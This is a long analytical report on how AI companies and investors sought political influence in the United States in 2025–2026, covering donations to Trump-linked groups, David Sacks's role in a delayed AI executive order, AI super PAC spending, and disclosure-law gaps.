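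That is plausible for an ordinary rich donor, but less so for the most famous founders. An ordinary donor needs some way to get a meeting, whereas almost any president would take a call from the head of Meta, even without a donation. Such founders have access because of the companies they run, and a donation may only make the conversation friendlier.

### What AI donors gave to Trump's causes

President Trump cannot run again, yet his fundraising since the 2024 election has been far larger than any earlier president's at the same stage. The main super PAC supporting him, MAGA Inc., raised $305 million by early February 2026, according to the Brennan Center's *Pro-Trump Super PAC Raises Record-Breaking $305 Million* (2026). Groups supporting Joe Biden raised $57 million over the comparable period, when he was expected to seek re-election. Donors of $1 million or more supplied 96 per cent of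 MAGA Inc.'s money.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave MAGA Inc. $25 million in September 2025. That was almost a quarter of what the group raised between 1 July and 22 December, according to News Channel Nebraska's *Trump's super PAC builds a nearly $300 million cash stockpile*. NOTUS's *A New Generation of MAGA Megadonors Is Emerging* reports that the couple gave another $25 million to Leading the Future that autumn. Before then, Brockman's largest federal contribution was $2,700 to Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign. Explaining the new donations, Brockman said the government must work closely with the people who build AI so that the country develops it responsibly and stays competitive.

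Elon Musk gave MAGA Inc. $5 million on 27 June 2025, which NOTUS notes was only weeks after a bitter public quarrel with Trump. The investor Marc Andreessen gave $3 million, according to Schouten in *Trump's super PAC in powerful financial position*. These gifts are documented because super PACs must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission.

MAGA Inc. also sold seats at dinners hosted by Trump. Public Citizen's *Another Trump-Affiliated List You Should See* (2025) lists at least four "candlelight dinners" at $1 million a plate and a "Crypto & AI Innovators Dinner" at $1.5 million a plate. Public Citizen is a consumer group and a persistent critic of Trump, but the ticket prices are a matter of fact. Guests bought an evening in the president's company, which is the second step of the route, though nobody has shown what they asked for.

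Trump's second inauguration raised $245 million, also a record. The Brennan Center names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, among the AI donors to Trump's inauguration fund and super PAC. Private donors are also paying for a new White House ballroom, which Trump says will cost $400 million. The White House's list of ballroom donors, which PBS published, includes Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Palantir but gives no amounts. According to the Associated Press' *These Are The 37 Donors Helping Pay For Trump’s $300M Dollar Ballroom*, the list omitted Nvidia, whose chief executive had spoken publicly about the company's donation.

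Microsoft later told Senator Elizabeth Warren that a fundraiser had contacted it about a possible donation. Amazon said it had discussed amounts and a donors' dinner with the fundraising group from August 2025, according to Senator Warren's office (2026). So at least some of the pressure came from the White House's side, and a company might donate to avoid disfavour rather than to win favour.

Fortune (2026) reports a Public Citizen analysis in which 16 of 27 corporate donors to the ballroom faced federal enforcement actions or had seen the administration suspend them, including antitrust cases or merger reviews involving Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. An earlier count found that 16 of 24 had government contracts. But these are some of the largest companies in America, and almost any list of them would include many federal contractors and many firms in trouble with a regulator.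 The analysis shows that the donors had reasons to want the president's goodwill. Showing that they received something in return for donating would require comparing their cases with those of similar companies that gave nothing.

Donors have also received jobs. The Brennan Center lists several people who gave MAGA Inc. seven-figure sums and hold posts in the administration, including Jared Isaacman, who gave $2 million and runs NASA. None of those listed was in charge of AI policy. David Sacks received the appointment that mattered most to AI companies.

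### David Sacks in and out of office

Sacks is a Silicon Valley venture capitalist and podcast host who held a fundraiser for Trump in San Francisco in June 2024. That December, Trump chose him as the White House's "AI and crypto czar". Sacks took the job as a special government employee, a temporary status that normally allows up to 130 days of work a year. This let him stay at the investment firm Craft Ventures while helping to write policy for an industry in which the firm invests.

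Federal law makes it a crime for executive branch employees to work on matters that affect their own finances, but the government can waive the ban if the interest is too small to be likely to affect the integrity of the employee's work. Sacks agreed to sell some holdings and received waivers covering both cryptocurrency and AI. In November 2025 The New York Times counted 708 technology investments that Sacks still held personally or through Craft, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. A spokeswoman for Sacks denied that he had a conflict of interest and said he had followed the ethics rules and that public service had cost him money.

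The figure of 449 makes the conflict look more specific than it is. Many software companies now describe themselves as AI companies, but most of them buy access to frontier models rather than build them, so a rule about testing frontier models would hardly affect them directly. Still, somebody with hundreds of such holdings gains when investors are enthusiastic about AI, and might reasonably fear any rule that could dampen that enthusiasm.

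The defence of appointments like this one is that the government needs people who understand the industry. Few career officials have built or financed a technology company, and officials who know nothing about the subject may rely on lobbyists. Hardly any investors would agree to serve for a few months if they had to sell everything first. This is a good argument for hiring people like Sacks, but a weaker one for letting them keep their investments, since they would still understand the industry after selling. Sacks had also argued in public for fast, lightly regulated AI development, and probably would have done so even without investments in AI.

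Sacks stepped down in late March 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*), but he continued to attend official briefings on AI policy and could still telephone the president. News reports from that spring sometimes call him a former czar and sometimes a current adviser.

### The order Trump would not sign

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Mythos, from the public because it was so good at finding flaws in software. Officials from several agencies spent weeks negotiating an executive order in response. The order asked agencies to set up a voluntary system in which developers would let the government examine their most capable models early, so that it could find and fix weaknesses before criminals exploited them. The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign it on Thursday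 21 May. The White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying to Washington, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026).

*Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026), published by Politico, gives the most detailed account of that morning, based on a senior White House official and other unnamed sources. Sacks had reviewed the order that week, and officials believed he supported it. On Wednesday night he began to object, and on Thursday morning he called Trump without telling even his own staff. He told Trump that companies were already cooperating and that federal reviews would slow them down and help China. He was also worried that a voluntary system might one day become compulsory. Sacks did not respond to Politico's request for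 comment.

Accounts conflict on what part Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, played in Trump's decision not to sign the AI executive order. The Washington Post reported that calls from Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks convinced him not to sign, and Semafor's own unnamed sources gave much the same account. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* places all three conversations between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. But The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order* quotes Musk's denial that he influenced the decision, in which he said Trump "only spoke to me after declining to sign". Meta said the same about Zuckerberg.

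Everyone agrees that Musk and Zuckerberg spoke to Trump. Both men had reason to play down their influence, and the sources on the other side may have had reason to exaggerate it. If Trump decided early on Thursday, the two could have spoken to him within the period Axios gives but too late to affect his decision. Their influence is therefore reported but disputed, whereas several outlets report Sacks's call and nobody has publicly denied it.

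The industry was divided over the order. OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, had told reporters the week before that the company believed in working with the government on safety, and Kahn reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic had indicated support. Other companies wanted to cut the government's access period from 90 days to 14. According to The Daily Beast, one White House official told Politico that all the companies had agreed to abide by the draft.

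These divisions are evidence against the idea that the largest donor decides the policy. Eight months before the cancellation, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife had given MAGA Inc. $25 million, more than any other AI donor named in the filings, yet OpenAI was on the losing side on 21 May. Brockman's own politics may differ from the company's, since NOTUS notes that he has argued for minimal regulation. Even so, the winning side succeeded that morning through a personal relationship with President Trump and the ability to use it at the last moment.

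### Two nearly identical texts

Trump signed an order with the same title twelve days later, on 2 June, without a ceremony. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed the full May draft, and the Federal Register published the signed version as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

| Provision | May draft | Signed order |
| --- | --- | --- |
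| Developers' participation | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Government's early access | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Who decides which models qualify | Director of the National Security Agency | The same |
| Compulsory licensing | The section authorises none | The same, word for word |
| Commerce Department's part | Agencies consult the director of its standards institute | Agencies consult the commerce secretary, through that director |
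| Lead agency for sharing information on software flaws | Treasury | Treasury |

In both texts, the 90 or 30 days come before the developer shares the model with other "trusted partners", the outside organisations that get early access so that they can strengthen their defences. Many news reports describe this as a period before public release, which makes the government's turn seem later than it is.

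The comparison also casts doubt on some of what Sacks is said to have won. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) cites a source who credits Sacks with the shorter period, the voluntary framework and the restriction to advanced models, and says he pushed for the clause on licensing. Everything except the shorter period was already in the May draft. Sacks may have secured these points earlier, or defended them after 21 May against officials who wanted a stricter order, but the cancellation did not add them to the text.

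The cut from 90 days to 30 is modest, because the system was voluntary and a developer could always have offered less than the maximum. Still, an official maximum sets expectations, and a company that offered 30 days out of a possible 90 might have looked uncooperative. The shorter period may also be better policy. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who wanted Trump to sign the May draft, accepted that 90 days was a serious burden in a fast-moving industry and doubted that the government had enough staff to test every model in the queue. This makes it hard to argue that the change moved policy away from the public interest, which Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires.

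Opinions differed on who had won. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) notes that Politico called the shorter period the industry's "latest victory". In BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's briefing for clients, Vice President Vance's former counsel Sean Cooksey judged that Sacks had won a delay and then lost the larger fight. Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) quotes Senator Bernie Sanders's complaint that the order did almost nothing to protect Americans. Judging by the two versions of the order, Cooksey best describes what Sacks's call achieved. Sanders was making a different point, that the order was weak to begin with, and neither version would have let the government stop a dangerous model.

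### Why Trump changed his mind twice

Sacks's call fits the timing of the cancellation much better than Trump's general dislike of regulation does. One of Axios's sources explained the cancellation by saying that Trump "just hates regulation", and he had revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office and signed another against state AI laws. But he also disliked regulation on Tuesday, when the cancelled order was still going ahead, and he signed almost the same text twelve days later. The call probably worked as well as it did because Sacks told Trump something he was already inclined to believe.

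Trump cited competition with China, telling reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead. Sacks had made that argument to him the same morning, so it is hard to treat China as a cause separate from Sacks's influence. The signed order also left the supposed threat to America's lead mostly in place, which suggests that fear of China was not Trump's only reason.

Disputes between agencies could also have stopped the order. The Commerce Department wanted to keep its leading role in testing models, the intelligence agencies wanted a larger one, and a technology industry source asked Axios why the Treasury should lead on software flaws at all. The new reference to the commerce secretary looks like a small concession. But the Treasury and the National Security Agency kept their roles in the signed order, so Trump evidently did not need to settle the dispute before signing.

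Four people told Cai and colleagues that the event was also cancelled because several chief executives could not attend at short notice. Their absence may have made cancelling easier, but it would be a poor reason to criticise the order's contents in front of reporters.

Accounts of the May cancellation tend to leave out the June reversal, which is also evidence about influence. In WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, unnamed officials credit Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, with reviving the order alongside Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Executives at several of the largest AI companies helped by telling the administration that it could not put off a decision forever. Sacks joined the decisive meeting by phone, and Trump approved the order that night because he thought enough of the industry would accept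 30 days.

The best-supported account is that one well-connected investor delayed a mild order by twelve days and probably helped shorten one period in it, and that senior officials and other AI companies then got it signed. Frontier AI firms had a great deal of influence on both sides at every stage. More than 60 conservative figures, including Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, had written to ask for compulsory testing, but neither version of the order came close to requiring it.

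### From the June order to the September Accord

Federal policy moved further toward oversight during the rest of 2026, though oversight remained voluntary. On 29 September, Trump and leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration now uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls were due by 31 January 2027.

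Two of the six companies, Meta and SpaceX, belong to Zuckerberg and Musk, who reportedly helped kill the May order. If they had wanted to keep the government out of AI safety entirely, and had been able to, there would have been no Accord. Their influence may have been weaker than the reports from May implied. They may also have preferred promises to rules, because a company can help write its own promises and pays no fine for breaking them. In May, Frazier and Rozenshtein had described voluntary measures as the ceiling of the administration's AI policy, and the Accord did not go beyond such measures.

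### The end of Biden's reporting rule

In September 2026 the investigative news outlet The Lever linked the industry's donations to the end of Biden-era reporting requirements for AI developers. Biden's 2023 order had made companies share their safety test results with the government, and in September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to require such reports regularly. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department finalized the rule.

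The timing makes it less likely that the gifts caused the repeal. In their July 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal Biden's AI order because, they said, it hindered innovation. Musk endorsed Trump a few days later. The inauguration gifts came after the election, when Trump was already committed to the repeal, and the Brockmans gave their $25 million eight months after it.

A weaker version of the claim is harder to dismiss. Musk's election spending may have helped Trump win, and if Trump had lost there would have been no repeal. Technology investors may also have influenced the platform through conversations that left no record. Later gifts might have made the administration less willing to bring the reporting rule back, although there is no sign that it ever considered doing so. The gifts and the repeal are documented, but a link between them is only possible, because there is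 no direct evidence for any of these three effects.

### What the law requires people to disclose

American law covers the first step of this route fairly well and the later ones badly. MAGA Inc. must name its donors, but in a year without federal elections it reports only twice. The Brockmans' gift of September 2025 first appeared in a filing covering the period to 22 December, so for at least three months the public could not have connected it with any decision Trump made. Inaugural committees may accept gifts of any size but must name their larger donors within 90 days of the ceremony.

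Donors who want privacy have other options. Amazon arranged its ballroom gift through the Trust for the National Mall, a non-profit, and the White House chose what to publish about the donors. An official told the Associated Press that some companies did not want their names released until disclosure rules required it. The dark money group Securing American Greatness gave MAGA Inc. more than $21 million in 2025, according to the Brennan Center. The super PAC's filing would name the group but not the people who gave to it.

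The conflict-of-interest law applies to government employees, including temporary ones like Sacks in 2025, but not to the president, the vice president or private citizens who advise the president. Former senior officials generally may not lobby their old department on behalf of others for a year after leaving, but they may speak for themselves. Whether any of these rules applied to Sacks on 21 May depends on his status after March and whether he was speaking for anyone else.

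Lobbying law hardly applies to founders. People have to register as lobbyists only if a client or employer pays them to lobby and lobbying takes up at least a fifth of the time they work for that client or employer over three months. The head of a large company will almost never meet that condition, however important the calls are. Companies have to report each quarter how much they spend on lobbying and on which subjects, but not whether their chief executive called the president.

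The Brennan Center wants full disclosure of donations, limits on spending and public financing of campaigns. These measures would make donations smaller and easier to trace, but they would not have affected Sacks's call, which didn't require a donation. A prompt public log of outside contacts about pending orders would have been more useful here, because it could have shown whether Musk and Zuckerberg spoke to Trump before or after the decision. The public cannot request White House records until five years after a president leaves office, which for Trump means 2034. If the calls went to a personal phone, there may be no record to request.

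## Election spending as reward and threat

A private call to the president works only for people whose calls the president takes, and only on matters the president can decide alone. New laws need the votes of hundreds of legislators in Congress and the states. Election spending can influence all of them at once, because each can see what happens to colleagues who please or annoy a rich donor. It can change both who wins and how the winners behave in office. News coverage is mostly about who wins, which is easy to count, but the effect on behaviour may be larger.

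### How the networks work

Leading the Future and Public First have much the same structure. Each has a lead super PAC, one arm that backs Democrats, another that backs Republicans, and a non-profit that can keep its donors secret.

Nearly all of Leading the Future's money comes from a few people. Besides the Brockmans' $25 million, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had each given $25 million by the end of March 2026. Transformer's *Leading the Future* (2026) records $75.5 million in receipts from Federal Election Commission filings, and all but about $500,000 came from these donors. The lead super PAC passes money to its Democratic arm, Think Big, and its Republican arm, American Mission, which buy the advertisements.

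Most of Public First's money enters through its non-profit, Public First Action, so it is harder to trace. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) gives figures that add up to about $24 million passed from the non-profit to its three super PACs. Anthropic is the non-profit's only disclosed donor, but it gave its first $20 million on condition that the money not be used to influence federal elections (Transformer, *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*). If the group kept to that condition, much of the $24 million must have come from donors the public cannot identify. Even under that condition, Anthropic's gift can support election spending, because paying for the group's other work frees the rest of its money for elections.

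The advertisements often have nothing to do with AI. Koltai, writing for the investigative outlet Bellingcat, examined more than 300 online video campaigns. Think Big praised a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA", while American Mission called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". The same donors ultimately paid for both. Public First's arms also backed a Republican and a Democrat in Texas with opposite messages about Trump. None of these advertisements mentions AI.

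Advertising on other issues makes sense if AI changes few votes. AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance in a Blue Rose Research survey cited in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). An advertisement about something voters care about more is more likely to help the candidate, who will still know who paid for it. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that the spending was partly about "sending a signal to other politicians".

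The choice of races also suggests that the spending is aimed at politicians. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a tracker run by the writer Molly White, shows the network supporting candidates in dozens of races, many of whom would probably have won without help. The reporter Matt Sledge suggested in The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) that the aim may be to gain a few allies in Congress, since a handful of members who can block regulation may be as useful as members who can pass laws.

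### The crypto industry's example

Leading the Future copied its strategy from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and the two share a strategist. According to Sledge (2026) in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Fairshake built up a huge fund, used it to punish candidates who wanted rules the industry disliked, and gave money to actual or potential allies in both parties.

Fairshake's most famous target in 2024 was Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. It spent about $40 million against Brown, who lost. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes how Fairshake took credit almost immediately. Brian Armstrong, the head of the crypto exchange Coinbase, said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career".

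Brown might well have lost anyway, since Trump carried Ohio by about 11 points that year. Brown lost by fewer than 4. But politicians could worry about Fairshake defeating them without proof that it had defeated Brown. In July 2025 Congress passed a law the industry wanted on stablecoins (digital tokens tied to the value of a currency), and many Democrats voted for it. One cannot tell from their votes whether they agreed with the law, wanted Fairshake's help or were afraid of it.

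### Why a threat can work without being carried out

*The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (2013), by the economists Marcos Chamon and Ethan Kaplan, offers an explanation for why interest groups give politicians so little when government decisions are worth so much. It proposes that groups also gain influence by threatening to fund a politician's opponent. Suppose a group offers a legislator $1,000 for supporting its position and threatens to give the opponent $5,000 if the legislator refuses. A legislator who agrees gains $1,000 and avoids facing an opponent with an extra $5,000. Only the $1,000 appears in a filing, because the group never has to make the threatened contribution.

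The theory predicts that an interest group will give to only one side in a race, and that groups with narrow interests will mostly support likely winners. Chamon and Kaplan found both patterns in contributions to House candidates between 1984 and 1990. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a group that only wanted meetings would also give to likely winners. Super PACs, which arrived in 2010, made much bigger threats possible.

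Suppose a $10 million fund can afford to attack one legislator, and the attack would cut the target's chance of re-election by ten percentage points. Fifty legislators are deciding whether to back an AI safety bill. If all 50 do, and the fund picks its target at random, each has a 2 per cent chance of being attacked, and so faces an expected $200,000 of hostile spending and an expected drop of 0.2 percentage points in the chance of re-election. A legislator who cared about the bill at all would probably accept that risk.

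The risk is much greater if few others back the bill.

| Legislators backing the bill | Each one's chance of attack | Expected hostile spending | Expected loss in chance of re-election |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 2% | $200,000 | 0.2 points |
| 25 | 4% | $400,000 | 0.4 points |
| 10 | 10% | $1 million | 1 point |
| 5 | 20% | $2 million | 2 points |
| 1 | 100% | $10 million | 10 points |

Suppose each legislator would accept losing one point for the sake of the bill. Backing it is then worthwhile only if they expect at least nine colleagues to do so too. All 50 could therefore stay silent even though they would all vote for the bill together. The fund would still have its $10 million and could threaten the same people over next year's bill. It could frighten them more by promising to attack whoever introduced the bill, because the sponsor would lose the full ten points however many colleagues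 joined in.

A rival fund can weaken the threat by promising to defend the target. If its help halved the damage, five backers would be enough instead of ten. Brad Carson, a co-founder of Public First Action, made such a promise when he said that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards", according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

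When a threat of election spending works, the money is never spent, so researchers would have to look for its effects in legislators' behaviour. If legislators with difficult primaries ahead dropped their safety bills after Leading the Future appeared in August 2025, while similar colleagues who were about to retire kept sponsoring theirs, that would be good evidence of deterrence, because retiring members cannot lose an election. Staff emails that mentioned the fund would also be good evidence, as would legislators' on-the-record explanations of why they had withdrawn their support. The failure of safety bills would show very little by itself, because most bills on most subjects fail.

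Leading the Future's own spending fits the theory fairly well. According to Citation Needed's tracker, it spent about $29.4 million supporting candidates and $8.2 million opposing them, all of the latter against Alex Bores of New York. If the purpose was to frighten other legislators, spending that much against one candidate might have been enough.

### Money promised, received and spent

Published totals for AI-related election money differ by tens of millions of dollars. Some are the amount a group says it has raised, some are the amount it has reported receiving, and others are the amount it has spent for or against particular candidates.

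| Group | Announced | Reported receipts | Spent on candidates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leading the Future network | Over $140 million by April 2026 | $80.8 million | $37.6 million |
| Public First network | Over $80 million by June 2026 | About $30 million in its super PACs, mostly from its own non-profit | $26.4 million |
| Meta's committees | No total | Over $65 million | $1.9 million by June 2026 |
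| Innovation Council Action | $100 million | Undisclosed | None found by June 2026 |

Leading the Future said that it and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but NOTUS found only $50.3 million in the lead super PAC's filing. Koltai attributes the $125 million to election filings, but the two trackers that compile those filings show much less. The difference could be money that went to Build American AI, the network's non-profit, or that donors had promised but not yet paid, but nobody outside the network can check. By April the announced total had passed $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*.

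Transfers also make total spending easy to miscount. Koltai reports that the lead super PAC had paid out about $52 million, of which $40 million went to its two arms, Think Big and American Mission. Adding the $52 million to what the arms spent would count the same dollars twice.

The spending total for Public First adds the 1 December figures for its Democratic and Republican arms, taken respectively from Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026) and *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026). Totals for Anthropic's gifts depend on the date. In June, an unnamed source told Axios that the company had given nothing since its first $20 million. By November, Koltai put the total at $40 million.

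Meta runs at least four committees of its own, according to The Reform Compass' *Paying for Power*. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an independent tracker, shows that two of them spent money on state races in Texas and Illinois. The other two held $45 million and $20 million and were dormant in June 2026. The iceberg theory would predict large unused funds, but Meta may also not have decided yet how to use the money.

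Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, launched Innovation Council Action in March 2026 to support President Trump's AI agenda, and the group promised $100 million. David Sacks publicly welcomed it. The White House had reportedly disliked Leading the Future's support for Democrats. Almost three months after the launch, Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* found no election spending by the group in federal or state records, and reported that a promotional video had 15 views. A spokesperson said that earlier reports of the group's spending and structure were still accurate. As a non-profit, the group could delay reporting its total income, but it would have had to report direct spending on federal elections. It also planned to score legislators on their loyalty to Trump's AI agenda, which would make them nervous at little cost to the group.

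### Payments through Delaware companies

Super PACs must report their donors and whom they pay. Think Big reported giving 96.8 per cent of its payments, over $6.4 million, to a new company called Lantern Production Consultants. American Mission gave 94.4 per cent of its payments, over $4.1 million, to another new company, Summit Ridge Media Group. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* reports that both companies were registered in Delaware on the same day, a few weeks before the super PACs began spending millions on advertisements. A June filing by American Mission (2026) lists a $101,980 payment to Summit Ridge at a private mailbox in Reno, Nevada.

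Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint with the Federal Election Commission on 5 May 2026, arguing that two companies with no public presence could hardly have provided such a wide range of services themselves and must have been paying established firms, whose names the law requires the super PACs to disclose. Such firms might want to stay hidden because working against AI regulation is unpopular, or because political consultants usually work for only one party.

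The payments are documented, but they are only alleged to be a violation, and Leading the Future has said its tactics are legal. The commission lacked a quorum, so it could not rule on the complaint. The payments continued after the complaint. By late October, Think Big had paid $21.3 million to its company and American Mission had paid $17.4 million to its own, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises The Intercept's analysis.

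This hides the people who made and placed the advertisements, but the filings name the main donors, who matter more to someone asking who wants to influence AI policy.

### The race for New York's 12th District

New York's 12th District, in Manhattan, is so Democratic that the winner of the party's primary is almost certain to go to Congress. The seat was open in 2026 because Representative Jerry Nadler was retiring. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on the safety of the most capable AI models, ran for it. Leading the Future made Bores its first and most prominent target.

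By 19 February the network had spent $1.1 million attacking Bores, and Public First's Democratic arm was starting to spend $450,000 to support him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Both sides spent far more before the vote on 23 June, though published totals for the race still differ.

| Source | For Bores | Against Bores | Coverage |
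| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Citation Needed | $13.2 million | $8.2 million | The two main networks |
| Transformer | $15.0 million | $8.2 million | The two main networks |
| Rogelberg | $19 million | $8 million | Other safety-minded super PACs as well |

Sledge's combined total of $21.3 million is close to the sum of Citation Needed's two figures, which come from separate pages of its tracker, including *Public First*. Rogelberg's total of $27 million is higher mainly because it includes more groups. The difference between $13.2 million and $15.0 million is harder to explain because both figures describe the same committee. Super PACs report late spending within 24 hours and again in their regular filings, and the two trackers may have reconciled those reports differently or recorded amendments at different times.

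Micah Lasher, another state legislator, won with 39 per cent of the vote. Bores came second, a few thousand votes behind. Lasher had been the favourite and had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* reports that Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres. In the victory speech, Lasher told both AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

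Bores's defeat was not a clear win for Leading the Future, which had attacked him. His supporters spent far more than the network did, and the seat went to somebody with similar views on AI. Leading the Future did not celebrate. If it wanted one fewer vote for AI regulation in Congress, it probably didn't get that, but it did keep out a legislator who knew the subject unusually well and would have made it a priority.

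Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and that the backlash had nearly won him the election. Calvin has an interest in saying so, and a little-known candidate could also have expected to rise in the polls over several months, especially with at least $13 million of supportive advertising. But Bores did make the attacks central to his campaign, and he later told The Intercept that they had raised AI's profile as an issue.

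Public First's help also exposed Bores to criticism. In a debate in early June, Lasher suggested that Bores would be beholden to the technology companies supporting the campaign, Fortune (2026) reported. Public First Action could not say that it had elected a champion of AI regulation, which Kovacevich thought was what it wanted.

A legislator considering sponsoring a safety bill could draw opposite lessons from this race. The candidate who wrote a safety law faced $8 million in attacks and lost. But other donors spent even more to help that candidate, and supporting the same law did not hurt the winner.

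### The November results

*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites White's tracker to report that AI super PACs spent about $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future and Public First spent roughly $64 million of that. The rest presumably came from smaller groups such as Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger regulation, and Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group.

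Little of the money went to competitive November races. The two main networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, and Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and had just over $20 million left at the end.

Its largest spending in a competitive general election supported Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, put the spending for Graham at nearly $4.1 million the morning after the election. Stan reported $4.8 million a day later, and White's tracker eventually showed $5.2 million. One of the committees involved began advertising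 only in mid-October, so some of the increase probably comes from late filings.

Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, but its own record was mixed. It spent about $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican who lost. It also spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques win a Republican primary in Alabama, but he lost in November. Most of the Republicans whom either side backed in the closest races also lost.

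### Whether the spending worked

Democrats did very well that year and won control of Congress. A network that had backed Republicans in close races would have lost most of them regardless of how good its advertisements were. The results are therefore weak evidence of whether AI money helps or hurts a candidate.

Win rates are even weaker evidence of what the spending achieved. Fairshake claimed that its side won 86 of the 93 races it entered in 2026 (92 per cent). White found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 that were competitive. Had it won only half of the competitive races, as expected by chance, it would still have won about 90 per cent of these 92 races. Fairshake's record looks much worse when measured by spending, because about half of its $154.5 million went to losing campaigns. Sherrod Brown won his race to return to the Senate even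 though crypto groups spent $64 million to stop him.

Research suggests that campaign spending does less than donors hope, at least in general elections. Candidates who expect to do well attract more money, so money and victory are correlated even if neither causes the other. The economist Steven Levitt (1994) partly addressed this problem by studying House races in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once. He found that differences in spending had very small effects on the vote. Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising, and their best estimate of the effect on how people voted in general elections was zero.

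Persuasion works better in primaries than in general elections because voters can't rely on party labels and many know little about the candidates. In a safe district, the primary also decides who goes to Congress. So the networks had a good reason to spend on primaries, apart from any embarrassment about AI.

Sledge and the campaigners he quotes think embarrassment was a large part of it. Public opinion of data centres worsened during the year, and voters rejected them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. In a poll of likely voters in three states, about three quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate if they knew an AI super PAC had helped. Guardrails Alliance, which opposes the industry's super PACs, commissioned the poll. The question also gave respondents information that most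 voters never get, because the advertisements rarely mention AI.

The spending probably did make AI more visible, as one would expect from Culpepper's work on noisy politics. Journalists wrote about the super PACs constantly, and candidates such as Bores and Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who won a state Senate race, used them as a campaign theme. But people had stronger reasons to notice AI, including electricity prices, jobs and building sites near their homes. *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, an In These Times opinion piece by two campaigners who had canvassed voters, argues that the money backfired but mostly cites these other concerns. The AI spending itself may have lost candidates votes, but there is little direct evidence that it did.

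The largest gap in the evidence concerns legislators who were never attacked. Their fear of the industry's money would have influenced which bills they introduced in 2025 and 2026, and none of the election trackers measures that effect. The threat has probably weakened since Brown's victory. But dozens of members of the new Congress received help from Leading the Future, and their votes on overriding state AI laws will be the first real test of what its spending bought. Those votes will need to be compared with what the members said before they received the help.

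### Proposals for reform

Campaign Legal Center wants stronger disclosure rules, so that the public can trace money through non-profits, and stricter enforcement of the requirement that super PACs act independently of candidates. It is also suing to challenge a 2024 Federal Election Commission opinion that lets outside groups coordinate door-to-door canvassing with candidates without counting the cost as a contribution (Campaign Legal Center, 2026). Its most ambitious aim is to overturn the legal framework, including the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United*, that lets corporations and billionaires spend unlimited sums on elections.

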